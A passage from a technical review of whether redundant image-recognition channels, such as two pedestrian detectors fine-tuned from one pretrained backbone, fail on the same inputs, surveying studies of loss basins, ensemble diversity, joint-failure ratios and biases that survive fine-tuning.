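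Stability depended on the task. Networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and fine-tuned on the ten-class CIFAR-10 were more stable than networks trained in the reverse order. In language models, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

### When fine-tuning changes the cues a network uses

A basin matters for safety if the networks in it rely on the same cues. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) calls two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. For example, two networks that both ignore the background but respond to an object's shape are similar in this sense.

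One experiment tested this by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that gave away the correct class. Networks were pretrained with the box in some fraction of the images and then fine-tuned on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of the training steps), the networks stayed linearly connected to their pretrained versions and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped relying on it. A barrier also appeared, even at a small learning rate, when the box had been a perfect guide to the class in pretraining. Those networks had never learned to use the rest of the image, so they had to change to learn the new task.

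In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues pretrained on images of which 60% contained the box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it. The table compares small-step fine-tuning with connectivity-based fine-tuning, which they designed to push a network out of its pretrained basin.

| Test images | Correct after small-step fine-tuning | Correct after connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
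| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, rest of the image swapped | 90.1% | 8.75% |

In the last row, "correct" means the class that the box indicates, so a lower figure is better, and guessing would give 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network does reasonably well on clean images, so testing on them would not reveal that the box still outweighs nearly everything else. If two channels each got only 17.5% right when the box was in a random position, they would both be wrong on the same images at least 65% of the time, however different they were in other ways.

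Connectivity-based fine-tuning nearly removed the dependence on the box here, but it worked less well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. With the box in 90% of the pretraining images, the network still followed the box in 46% of the swapped images. The method also needs images with and without the cue, so the developer must already know what the cue is. Natural cues may behave differently from a planted box, although Salman and colleagues found that some natural biases also survived full fine-tuning.

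Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after their hidden units are reordered to match, they must rely on different cues. They do not claim that linearly connected networks always rely on the same cues.

### One checkpoint, several basins

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint don't always end up in the same basin. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which set the head's initial weights and the order of the training data, yet they fell into two groups with barriers between them.

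The groups had learned different strategies. Models in the smaller group relied on shared words, so they tended to classify "the dog was scared by the cat" as following from "the dog scared the cat", while models in the larger group relied more on sentence structure. Longer training did not bring the groups together, because models well inside one group moved further into it. Juneja and colleagues also found separate groups on two other language tasks, and concluded that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint may tend to end up in a small set of basins instead of a single one.

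This is encouraging for redundancy because two channels from one checkpoint can learn to solve a task in different ways, but a developer can't rely on chance to make them differ. If 80% of runs end in one basin and 20% in another, two runs end in the same basin 68% of the time. Juneja and colleagues contrasted their results with image classification, where runs from one checkpoint had consistently reached the same basin. They suggested that image classifiers may depend more on local textures and less on overall structure, but left the search for separate basins there to future work.

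### Does a shared basin mean shared errors?

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same random start on separate halves of CIFAR-10, under conditions that kept each pair in one loss basin. They compared the errors of these pairs with those of networks from different random starts. Two ResNets from one basin gave the same wrong answer 19.7% of the time, against 10.5% for ResNets from different starts. Both networks were wrong, whether or not their answers matched, 24.2% of the time for pairs from one basin and 18.6% for pairs from different starts.

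Networks in the same basin failed together more often, and when they did, they were more likely to agree on the wrong answer, which a monitor that looks for disagreement would miss. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same-basin group included blends of trained networks, and blends resemble the networks they come from. In other runs, with small batches of images per training step, Hepburn and colleagues found that training on different halves of the data was enough to send two deep networks to different basins. None of these networks started from shared pretrained weights, which would tend to keep them in the same basin.

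A shared basin makes common errors more likely but does not guarantee them, as the linear example shows. The training inputs all have a third coordinate of zero, so the training loss contains no information about that coordinate. On these inputs, the weights (3, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0) give identical scores, as does every blend of the two, so both classifiers are in the same basin. Yet a shift of 1 along the third coordinate changes the first classifier's score by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged.

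Experiments with deep networks also find variety within a basin. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) used distillation to recreate, within one basin, much of the diversity of networks from several basins, although ordinary training did not find such varied networks there. A chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that several accurate networks in one low-loss region had only a few correct predictions in common. *Flat oceans* (2026) found that two small networks trained on handwritten digits can differ appreciably in their outputs even when loss is low along the line between them.

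Networks in separate basins can also make the same errors. Reordering a network's hidden units often puts a barrier between the old and new weights, even though both versions make exactly the same mistakes. A barrier is therefore evidence of diversity only if a check shows that reordering does not remove it.

The two pedestrian detectors have different heads and different losses, so there is no single loss to measure along a line between the complete networks. A developer could check whether each backbone is still connected to the original checkpoint, but this check would not measure how often the detectors fail together.

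## Do channels from the same pretrained weights fail on the same inputs?

Answering this requires comparing networks that all start from one checkpoint with networks that start from several, while keeping everything else the same, including the test. Some image classification experiments come close to this design. Most report the accuracy of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Averaging helps more when the networks make different mistakes, so ensemble accuracy gives some idea of how much their failures overlap.

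### One checkpoint or five

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) used five ResNet-50 checkpoints, each pretrained on ImageNet from a different random initialization. They fine-tuned networks from these checkpoints on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. They then built ensembles of five networks, taking either all five from one checkpoint or one from each. They repeated the experiment with checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet without labels.

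| Pretraining | Test images | Ensemble from one checkpoint | Ensemble from five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% |
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% |
| With labels | SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.65% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.14% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 88.10% |
| Without labels | SUN-397 | 65.77% | 67.04% |

Ensembles of five networks from separate pretrained checkpoints were always more accurate than ensembles of five from one checkpoint, but they made only 4% to 8% fewer errors. The individual networks were equally accurate in both groups, so the gain must come from differences between the networks. With labelled pretraining, a single network classified 84.47% of CIFAR-100 correctly. Accuracy was 1.2 percentage points higher with five networks from one checkpoint and 2.4 points higher with five from separate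 checkpoints.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also measured how often two networks gave different answers, which puts a limit on how rarely they fail together. Let e be the error rate of each network, j the share of images that both get wrong, and d the share on which their answers differ. The answers differ when exactly one network is right, on a share 2(e − j) of images, or when both are wrong in different ways, on a share m. So

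d = 2(e − j) + m, which means j = e − d/2 + m/2 ≥ e − d/2

With labelled pretraining, the error rate e on CIFAR-100 was 15.5%. Two networks from one checkpoint disagreed on about 9.4% of images, so both were wrong on at least 10.9%. For two networks from separate checkpoints, these figures were 12.8% and 9.1%. If the failures were independent, both networks would be wrong on 2.4% of images. The joint-failure ratio R is therefore at least 4.5 for the first pair and 3.8 for the second. The maximum possible R is 6.4.

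These are minimums, and the true gap may be smaller. If all the extra disagreement between separate checkpoints came from images to which both networks assigned different wrong classes, the two pairs would fail together equally often. That seems unlikely, but some of the extra disagreement probably does come from such images, since there are 100 classes to confuse.

Even networks from separate checkpoints failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On the minimum figures, using separate checkpoints removed only about a fifth of the excess joint failures. But the five checkpoints had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the experiment shows only the effect of a different random start, not how much checkpoints trained on different images would help.

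The researchers also tried to get more varied networks from one checkpoint. After fine-tuning, they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate and saved a network at the end of each cycle. With large enough steps, the networks left the pretrained basin. On CIFAR-100, with label-free pretraining, they then disagreed as much, relative to their error rates, as networks from separate checkpoints. But their average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.5%, and the ensemble's accuracy fell to 85.6%, below that of ordinary fine-tuning. A gentler version that stayed in the basin reached 87.6% and closed part of the gap to five checkpoints, but it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on corrupted images.

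### Different pretraining, little training data

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, compared sources of variety among ensemble members on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. The tasks ranged from recognising pets to estimating the distance to a vehicle in KITTI, a driving dataset. The ensembles had up to 15 members, all ResNet-50s pretrained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection.

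| Source of variety | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, different random seeds | 74.9% |
| One checkpoint, different fine-tuning settings | 75.6% |
| "Expert" checkpoints | 76.4% |
| 15 separately pretrained checkpoints | 76.5% |
| Both kinds of checkpoint together | 76.8% |

The separately pretrained checkpoints beat the best single-checkpoint method in the table by 0.9 points, a gap similar to those in the previous experiment. But ensembles of experts were about as accurate as ensembles from separate pretraining runs, even though nearly all the experts started from the same general network. The researchers made each of these experts by training that network a little longer on a slice of the pretraining images.

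Ensembles of randomly chosen experts did worse than ensembles of experts chosen to suit each task, so the experts' gain in accuracy came partly from better individual networks.

Mustafa and colleagues also tested ensembles on altered versions of ImageNet, including blurred images, artwork and objects seen from unusual angles. Ensembles of experts beat ensembles built from one checkpoint with varied settings by an average of 2.2 points. This is encouraging for unfamiliar road scenes, but most of the experts were derived from the same earlier model, so the result supports varying the pretraining data more than it supports using models with no shared ancestor.

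### Ensemble accuracy and joint misses

In the running example, the car brakes when either pedestrian detector reports a person, so the two detectors are not an ensemble. Ensemble accuracy can change while the number of joint misses stays the same.

Suppose channel A gives a pedestrian a score of 60%, channel B gives 30%, and anything above 50% counts as a detection. The average is 45%, so an ensemble that averages the scores would miss the person. If B's score rises to 45%, the average becomes 52.5% and the ensemble detects the person. Only A detects the person in both cases, so a car that brakes when either channel detects someone would brake both times, and the number of joint misses doesn't change.

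Classification accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Confusing two kinds of room on SUN-397 lowers it as much as missing a person would. The networks tested were wrong on 2% to 40% of images, while a detector in a car might miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. A shared checkpoint could have a larger or smaller effect on such rare failures than in these experiments.

### When sharing did no harm

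In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues measured joint failures directly. They trained pairs of models on photographs of celebrities, one to recognise earrings and the other necklaces. They trained some pairs from random weights, trained only a head on CLIP's frozen image encoder for others, and fully fine-tuned CLIP for the rest. All the models had the same architecture.

R was highest for the pairs trained from scratch, lower for the frozen backbone and lowest for full fine-tuning. The researchers had expected the pairs that shared CLIP to fail together more.

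They conjecture that a narrow training set did more to make models fail together than a shared checkpoint did. The models trained from scratch had seen only the celebrity photographs, so both could learn the quirks of that collection. For instance, if most people with jewellery in the photographs had long hair, both models might learn to use hair length to detect jewellery and then fail on the same short-haired people. CLIP had learned from a much larger set of web images, which may have kept the models based on it from relying on such quirks. The paper's separate experiments with tables of personal data are consistent with this. Models trained on the same sample of people generally failed together more than models trained on separate samples, even though their individual error rates were almost identical.

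The result is a good reason not to assume that training a channel from scratch makes it independent. It is weaker evidence on whether two channels should share a checkpoint, because no pair used two different pretrained checkpoints. The models also did different tasks, so a joint failure meant that one model was wrong about a person's earrings and the other was wrong about the same person's necklace. The comparison went the other way for the clip art networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, where the fine-tuned pair had the higher ratio.

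The difference between frozen and fully fine-tuned backbones fits the idea that more sharing means more joint failures. With language models, frozen backbones again had the highest ratio. But a third method, which left 99.92% of the language model's weights unchanged, produced about as many joint failures as full fine-tuning. The number of weights two channels share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they fail together.

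Rubachev, Alekberov and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Pretraining Objectives for Tabular Deep Learning*, found that fine-tuning one checkpoint 15 times with different random seeds gave ensembles about as good as those from 15 separate pretraining runs. They tested this on 11 tabular datasets, on subjects such as house prices and weather.

Here, though, pretraining used the same table as the final task, so no outside dataset could introduce a bias, and a second pretraining run changed only the random start. That can't fully explain the result, since Sadrtdinov and colleagues also varied only the random start and did find a gap. The tabular networks were much simpler than a ResNet-50, which may matter too. Either way, the study is weak evidence about image backbones pretrained on ImageNet or web data.

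### Frozen backbones on unfamiliar images

Two channels could make different mistakes on ordinary images and still fail together when conditions change. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines this for heads trained on one frozen CLIP encoder. The researchers varied the head's initial weights, the order of the training images, or the random 10% of images used for training, changing only one at a time. They compared how often the models agreed on ordinary images and on altered ones, such as pixelated copies.

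When only the order or the selection of images varied, the models agreed almost as often on the altered images as on the ordinary ones, even though their accuracy fell, so they must have failed together more often. In a hypothetical example, if each model's error rate rises from 5% to 25% while the two keep disagreeing on 4% of images, the share that both get wrong rises from at least 3% to at least 23%, by the inequality above.

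Starting the heads from different random weights brought agreement into line with accuracy. This is closer to the case of two suppliers, who would normally initialise their heads separately, but the failures are still far from independent. If two models are each right on 80% of images and agree on 80%, both are wrong on at least 10%, compared with 4% if they failed independently.

The paper tried to use agreement to estimate accuracy on unlabeled images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by 15% on average with random heads, but by 36% to 37% when only the training images or their order varied. A car that treats agreement between two closely related channels as a sign that both are right could make a similar mistake.

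### Redundant networks without pretraining

Some of the overlap in all these results would exist without a shared backbone. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured this overlap between small networks that all started from random weights, so no pair shared a pretrained backbone. They wanted to know whether redundancy could reduce the testing that automated cars need, but they used simple images (EMNIST handwritten letters and CIFAR-10) instead of road scenes.

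They measured the correlation ρ between the two networks' failures, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. If each network fails at rate p, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

and dividing by p² gives

R = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

A small correlation matters a lot when failures are rare. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.01, both miss the same pedestrian about 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent (R ≈ 11).

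The correlations in the experiment were much higher. In the table, "same" means the two networks had the same training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, and "different" means all three differed. The last column applies the formula to the average error rate.

| Images | Design | Average error rate | ρ | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
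| Letters | Different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 25.9% |

Training the networks on separate images accounted for nearly all of the drop in correlation. Changing the architecture or the initialisation method made almost no difference. The networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, even though every network reportedly trained on half of the data. On letters, the lower correlation and lower accuracy cancelled out, and joint failures stayed at 6.5%. On CIFAR-10, joint failures became more frequent even though the correlation fell. A supplier who reports only a low correlation may therefore be describing a worse pair of channels.

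Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether difficult images explained the correlation. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If the groups had fully captured difficulty, failures within each group would have been independent. In the most uncertain group, ρ was still about 0.25 for networks that differed in every way. In the most confident group it was close to 1, so when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Mislabelled test images may partly explain this. If the pattern holds for driving, a car could not rely on the channels' confidence to reveal their joint failures.

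Two other attempts reduced the correlation further. Training two letter-recognition networks with a penalty for making the same mistake brought ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Giving each of five networks a different view of a three-dimensional digit brought the average correlation down to 0.24, but the individual networks were right only 70% to 82% of the time.

Showing that a correlation is low enough also takes a lot of data. If two channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, R stays close to 1 only if ρ is well below 0.001. The margin of error of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of test scenes, so showing even that ρ is no more than 0.001 takes almost 4 million scenes at 95% confidence. Testing the two channels together on 3 million scenes without a joint miss would directly support a joint miss rate of one in a million, so the argument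 from independence saves no testing in this case.

### Object detectors on simulated roads

Nagao and Machida's study is the closest to the pedestrian example. They ran seven object detectors on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they reported the share of objects that at least one detector got right and the share that both got right. False detections count as errors, so a joint error is not always a missed object.

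R can be estimated from these figures. Let j be the share that both detectors get wrong and u the share that at least one gets wrong. The two error rates add up to j + u, because the sum counts the joint errors twice. For a given sum, the product of two rates is largest when they are equal, so

R ≥ j / ((j + u)/2)²

This estimate is approximate because the published shares are averages over images. The estimated minimum of R ranges from 1.8 to 4.1 across the pairs, so it is above 1 for every pair.

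The paper does not report where the seven detectors' weights came from, so it is unknown whether any of them started from the same pretrained weights. RetinaNet and FCOS both use a ResNet-50 backbone, but two networks of the same type can have entirely separate weights. FCOS had its highest joint-failure ratio with RetinaNet (R of at least 3.0), but RetinaNet had higher ratios, of 3.4 to 3.5, with three YOLO detectors, which use other backbones. The results therefore show no consistent effect of backbone type.

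The study includes one case in which the weights were certainly identical, because the researchers ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, on images from several cameras. The table compares a second copy of YOLOv8n, on a camera 30 cm to the left, with other detectors on the original camera.

| Added to YOLOv8n | Both wrong | R is at least |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 3.8 |
| YOLOv8n on a second camera | 15.5% | 4.1 |
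| SSD | 15.3% | 3.3 |
| YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 4.1 |
| RetinaNet | 10.0% | 3.5 |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| FCOS | 7.8% | 2.6 |

Adding another version of YOLO helped about as little as adding an exact copy on a second camera. The copy's figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers scored it against the objects visible from the centre camera, and the sideways shift between cameras causes errors of its own. Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with similar architectures make similar errors. That is plausible for the YOLO family, but shared training data or weights could have the same effect. SSD helped just as little despite its very different architecture, perhaps because it was the least accurate of the five detectors the researchers scored individually.

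### A controlled test for detectors

None of these studies compared pairs of detectors trained from one checkpoint with matching pairs trained from separate checkpoints by counting the pedestrians that both detectors in a pair missed. To resemble channels from two suppliers, the detectors in each pair would need different fine-tuning images and perhaps different tasks, and these differences would have to be the same in both groups. Individual detectors would also need similar miss rates across the groups, since the Wuppertal results show that a difference in accuracy can hide or reverse the effect. The comparison would need several checkpoints in case one was unusually good or bad.

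A third group could use checkpoints pretrained on different images. That would help separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared pretraining data, which matters because even models from different vendors can make the same mistakes.

Pretraining separate copies of a moderate-size backbone takes a manageable amount of compute. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU-hours to pretrain ten networks. They also ran some experiments with CLIP, but left out the comparison with separately pretrained copies because it would have taken too much compute. For the large models that developers are most likely to share, this comparison may depend on finding suitable existing checkpoints.

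The test set would also have to be large. If each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and a shared checkpoint raises R from 100 to 200, a test on 10,000 pedestrians would produce about one joint miss without the shared checkpoint and two with it, too few to tell the groups apart. With a million pedestrians, the expected counts would be 100 and 200.

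## Which biases survive fine-tuning?

A network has an inherited bias when it relies on a cue from pretraining even though the images used for fine-tuning do not support it. Lubana and colleagues' planted box is one such cue. If two pedestrian detectors inherit the same bias, both can fail in a scene where the cue is misleading. Researchers have mostly studied inherited biases in one network at a time, so any effect on a pair of detectors is an inference.

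Salman and colleagues tested several cues with frozen and fully fine-tuned backbones:

| Cue from pretraining | Target data | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square means "dog" | No squares | Bias survives | Bias survives, but weaker |
| Yellow square means "dog" | Squares at random on all classes | Bias partly survives | Bias disappears |
| People mean "dog" | No people | Bias survives | Bias survives |
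| Men look "old", women "young" | Equal numbers of each | Bias survives | Bias survives |
| Tennis balls and chain-link fences | Neither class present | Bias survives | Bias survives |

### The yellow square

For the first two rows, the researchers added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and left the labels unchanged. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result and adapted it to other image collections. They then measured how often the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

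P(wrong with the square | right without it)

A square can also cause mistakes by covering part of the picture, so they compared these networks with others pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.

Putting squares on a small percentage of the pretraining images was enough to create a bias that survived fine-tuning. Adding more squares made the original ImageNet network more sensitive to them, but the fine-tuned networks showed no clear trend. The strength of a bias in the upstream model may therefore be a poor predictor of its strength in a product.

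Salman and colleagues also repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other architectures. The bias again survived in frozen backbones, but after full fine-tuning, all the other architectures resisted the square better than ResNet-18 did.

Putting squares on random target images teaches the network that the square carries no information. With a frozen backbone, only the head can learn this. If the square changes features that the head also needs for recognizing real objects, the head can't ignore the square without losing information about those objects. This may be why some of the bias remained.

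### People with dogs, and age with gender

In the second experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs using ordinary photographs in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of 485 cats and 485 dogs, none of which included people. The fine-tuned network was still more likely to classify an image as a dog when a person was present. As in the linear example, fine-tuning on data in which a cue never varies does little to reduce the network's reliance on that cue.

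For the third experiment, they pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young within each gender. They tried fine-tuning sets that were all women, 80% women, and half women. In every case, the network relied more on gender than a network whose pretraining faces were also balanced by age within each gender.

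Full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the yellow-square bias but did not fully remove the gender bias. One possible reason is that a square is a single simple pattern, while the visual signs of age and gender overlap. Another is that the pretraining and target tasks were the same, so the biased network already did fairly well and had less to relearn.

### Tennis balls and chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues had planted or exaggerated these biases, but they found others in unmodified ImageNet. Adding a yellow circle to a picture tends to make an ImageNet-pretrained network predict "tennis ball", and adding a chain-like pattern tends to make it predict "chainlink fence".

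CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when the researchers laid either pattern over its test images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 predicted some classes far more often than others. On the same images, networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 predicted the ten classes almost equally often. The fence pattern had a similar effect on networks fine-tuned to recognise birds, flowers, food and scenes.

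This comparison shows which classes the networks chose, not how often they were right. On a balanced test set, an accurate network would spread its predictions evenly across the classes, but so would one that guessed at random. The experiment is good evidence that the cue survived and weaker evidence about how many extra mistakes it caused.

An inherited response to chain-like patterns might make it hard for the two pedestrian detectors to detect a person behind a mesh fence. If fences were rare in both teams' images, fine-tuning would do little to correct this in either detector.

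### Correcting a bias with the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They used ResNet-50s and always fine-tuned every layer. In their first test, they pretrained one network to classify gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They fine-tuned all four on 1,024 faces to recognise each of 11 attributes, and compared how often the networks wrongly reported an attribute in women and in men. The network pretrained on gender had a larger gap than all three others for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags.

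With more fine-tuning data, the choice of pretrained network made less difference, and it stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags. Models were more likely to inherit a bias when the attribute was hard to see compared with gender, or strongly correlated with gender in the target data.

They then tried to correct the bias by changing the mix of faces in the fine-tuning set, where women initially made up 20% of the people with eyebags. They raised this share either by collecting different faces or by giving more weight to some existing ones, and kept the test set the same. The table gives results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. A higher AUC means better detection of eyebags, and the gap is how much more often the network wrongly reported eyebags in men than in women.

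| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new faces | Gap, new faces | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

A modest change to the fine-tuning data removed much of the 46-point gap with little loss of accuracy. But the original fine-tuning set also linked eyebags to men, so some of the gap came from that set rather than from pretraining. The experiment shows that fine-tuning data can offset the total bias, but not how much of the bias came from each source.

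Wang and Russakovsky also studied gaps in the pretraining data, which are closer to the wheelchair example. They fine-tuned networks on 128 images of 15 kinds of household object. Ten percent of the images came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. On other Dollar Street images, a network pretrained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five answers 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on a more geographically diverse dataset. Raising the share of Dollar Street images from 10% to 20% increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. Using about 13 more Dollar Street photographs in fine-tuning therefore helped more than pretraining on the more diverse dataset, although accuracy was low throughout because there was so little training data.

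If this carries over to road scenes, adding wheelchair users to the fine-tuning images may improve a detector more than changing its backbone. Doing this in one channel might be enough. Suppose a misleading cue appears in 1,000 of every million scenes, and each detector has a 50% chance of missing the pedestrian in those scenes. In other scenes, each misses 1 in 2,000. Apart from the effect of this cue, their misses are unrelated. Both then miss the same pedestrian in about 250 scenes per million. If team A corrects its detector so that it misses 1 in 2,000 in every scene, joint misses fall to about one in two million, even though channel B is unchanged.

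### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. This fits the yellow-square experiment, in which the bias disappeared under full fine-tuning with balanced data, but it doesn't explain the age experiment, in which the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces.

Differences between pretrained models probably matter too. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, measured how closely networks associated objects such as cars and surfboards with men and women. They ranked these associations before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two rankings, where 1 means the order did not change. After fine-tuning on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the correlation was 0.87 for a ResNet-50 pretrained with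 labels, and 0.82 (SimCLR) and 0.37 (MoCo) for two ResNet-50s pretrained without labels. After fine-tuning on the much larger Open Images dataset, the correlations were 0.55, 0.67 and 0.27, respectively.

Each correlation is based on few associations, and a high value doesn't prove inheritance, because the target data may contain the same stereotypes. Still, SimCLR and MoCo had the same architecture and pretraining images, so a developer couldn't have used either the architecture or the images to predict how much bias would be inherited.

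A later study of CLIP, *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), found even less regularity across 29 versions used as backbones for captioning images and answering questions about them. No measure of social bias in the original models consistently predicted the bias in the finished ones. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which adapts each CLIP model to a frozen language model and makes their features more alike. This eases the concern about a single biased encoder, but channels built this way from different encoders might also become more alike, which would make them less useful as redundant channels.

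### The bias has to be known

Like connectivity-based fine-tuning, rebalancing works only if the developer already knows the cue. Salman and colleagues knew about the square because they had planted it, and Wang and Russakovsky had gender labels for their face images. A team that has never thought of chain-like patterns won't collect images of pedestrians with and without them. Its test images may also lack these patterns, and then the detector will pass despite the bias.

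When a team has to guess which cues will cause bias, each yes-or-no cue it adds to the list doubles the number of image groups it needs. A team would need images for 2¹¹, or 2,048, groups to balance ten such cues in every combination, with and without a pedestrian. Wang and Russakovsky also warn that correcting one bias may conflict with correcting another.

Automatic methods help only in part. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes searching a frozen network for suspicious cues without labels that identify them. But *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that on UrbanCars, a test in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading, correction methods that asked a language model to name the cue did worse than a simple classifier with no correction.

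A developer who finds a suspicious behaviour may still not know whether it matters. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network trained on ImageNet using 200 chest X-rays. In 123 of them, one attention head, an internal component that selects which parts of an image to draw on, focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text. After full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 of the 123.

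When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched this component off in an X-ray classifier, 5% of the diagnoses changed, at similar rates for affected and unaffected images. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the classifier may also have made little use of the corner text. The behaviour clearly survived fine-tuning, but it is unknown whether it caused any wrong diagnoses.

### Traces of the camera

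Some cues are nearly invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested whether the features of 47 frozen encoders reveal how an image was made. Using features from the best encoders trained, like CLIP, to match images with text, a simple classifier identified which of six compression settings an image had with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. With 95% of each photograph covered, the features of every encoder of this type still revealed the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

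These traces can interfere with recognition. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among many options. An encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect could drop below 85% accuracy when the wrong options came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

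*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traced the cause to the pretraining data. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so camera settings help predict the caption. When the researchers artificially strengthened such links, the networks became more sensitive to the traces. The DINO family, which trains without labels or captions, was less sensitive but still affected.

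They also tested two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One varied the colour and blur of the training images. The other, applied after training, added a layer that made the compression setting harder to recover. The table's third column shows the change in success at finding the matching photograph when the wrong options came from the other type of camera.

| Remedy | Identifies compression setting | Effect of camera type | ImageNet accuracy |
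|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Varied colour and blur | 30.7% | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

The added layer learned only from compression settings, but it also reduced the effect of the camera. This is a partial exception to the rule that a developer must know about a bias to correct it, since correcting for one low-level trace seems to help with related ones.

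Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much these traces affect finished products, and full fine-tuning might weaken them. If the traces do matter, a single change could affect both channels at once. For example, a car maker might switch to a new camera model throughout the car, or a software update might change the image compression. Two detectors with the same frozen encoder could then both receive shifted features, even though each had passed its tests before the change.

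### Position in the image

An encoder's features can depend on where something is in the image as well as what it is. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this by predicting each image patch's position from its features. They used microscope images of materials, which look much the same everywhere, so the image content gave little information about position. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position.

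| Encoder | R² |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small+) | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 (small) | 0.86 |
| SAM | 0.77 |
| DINO (small) | 0.66 |
| CLIP | 0.12 |
| Ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 0.07 |

*INSID3* (2026) also found a much stronger positional bias in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. Removing it made DINOv3 substantially better at matching corresponding points in different images.

SAM's bias may have come from pretraining and survived further training. Its encoder was first pretrained without labels, using a kind of training that also produces strong positional features (R² of 0.79 in a comparable network), and its developers then trained it to outline objects. Pawlowsky and colleagues could not tell whether the bias came from the first stage or the second.

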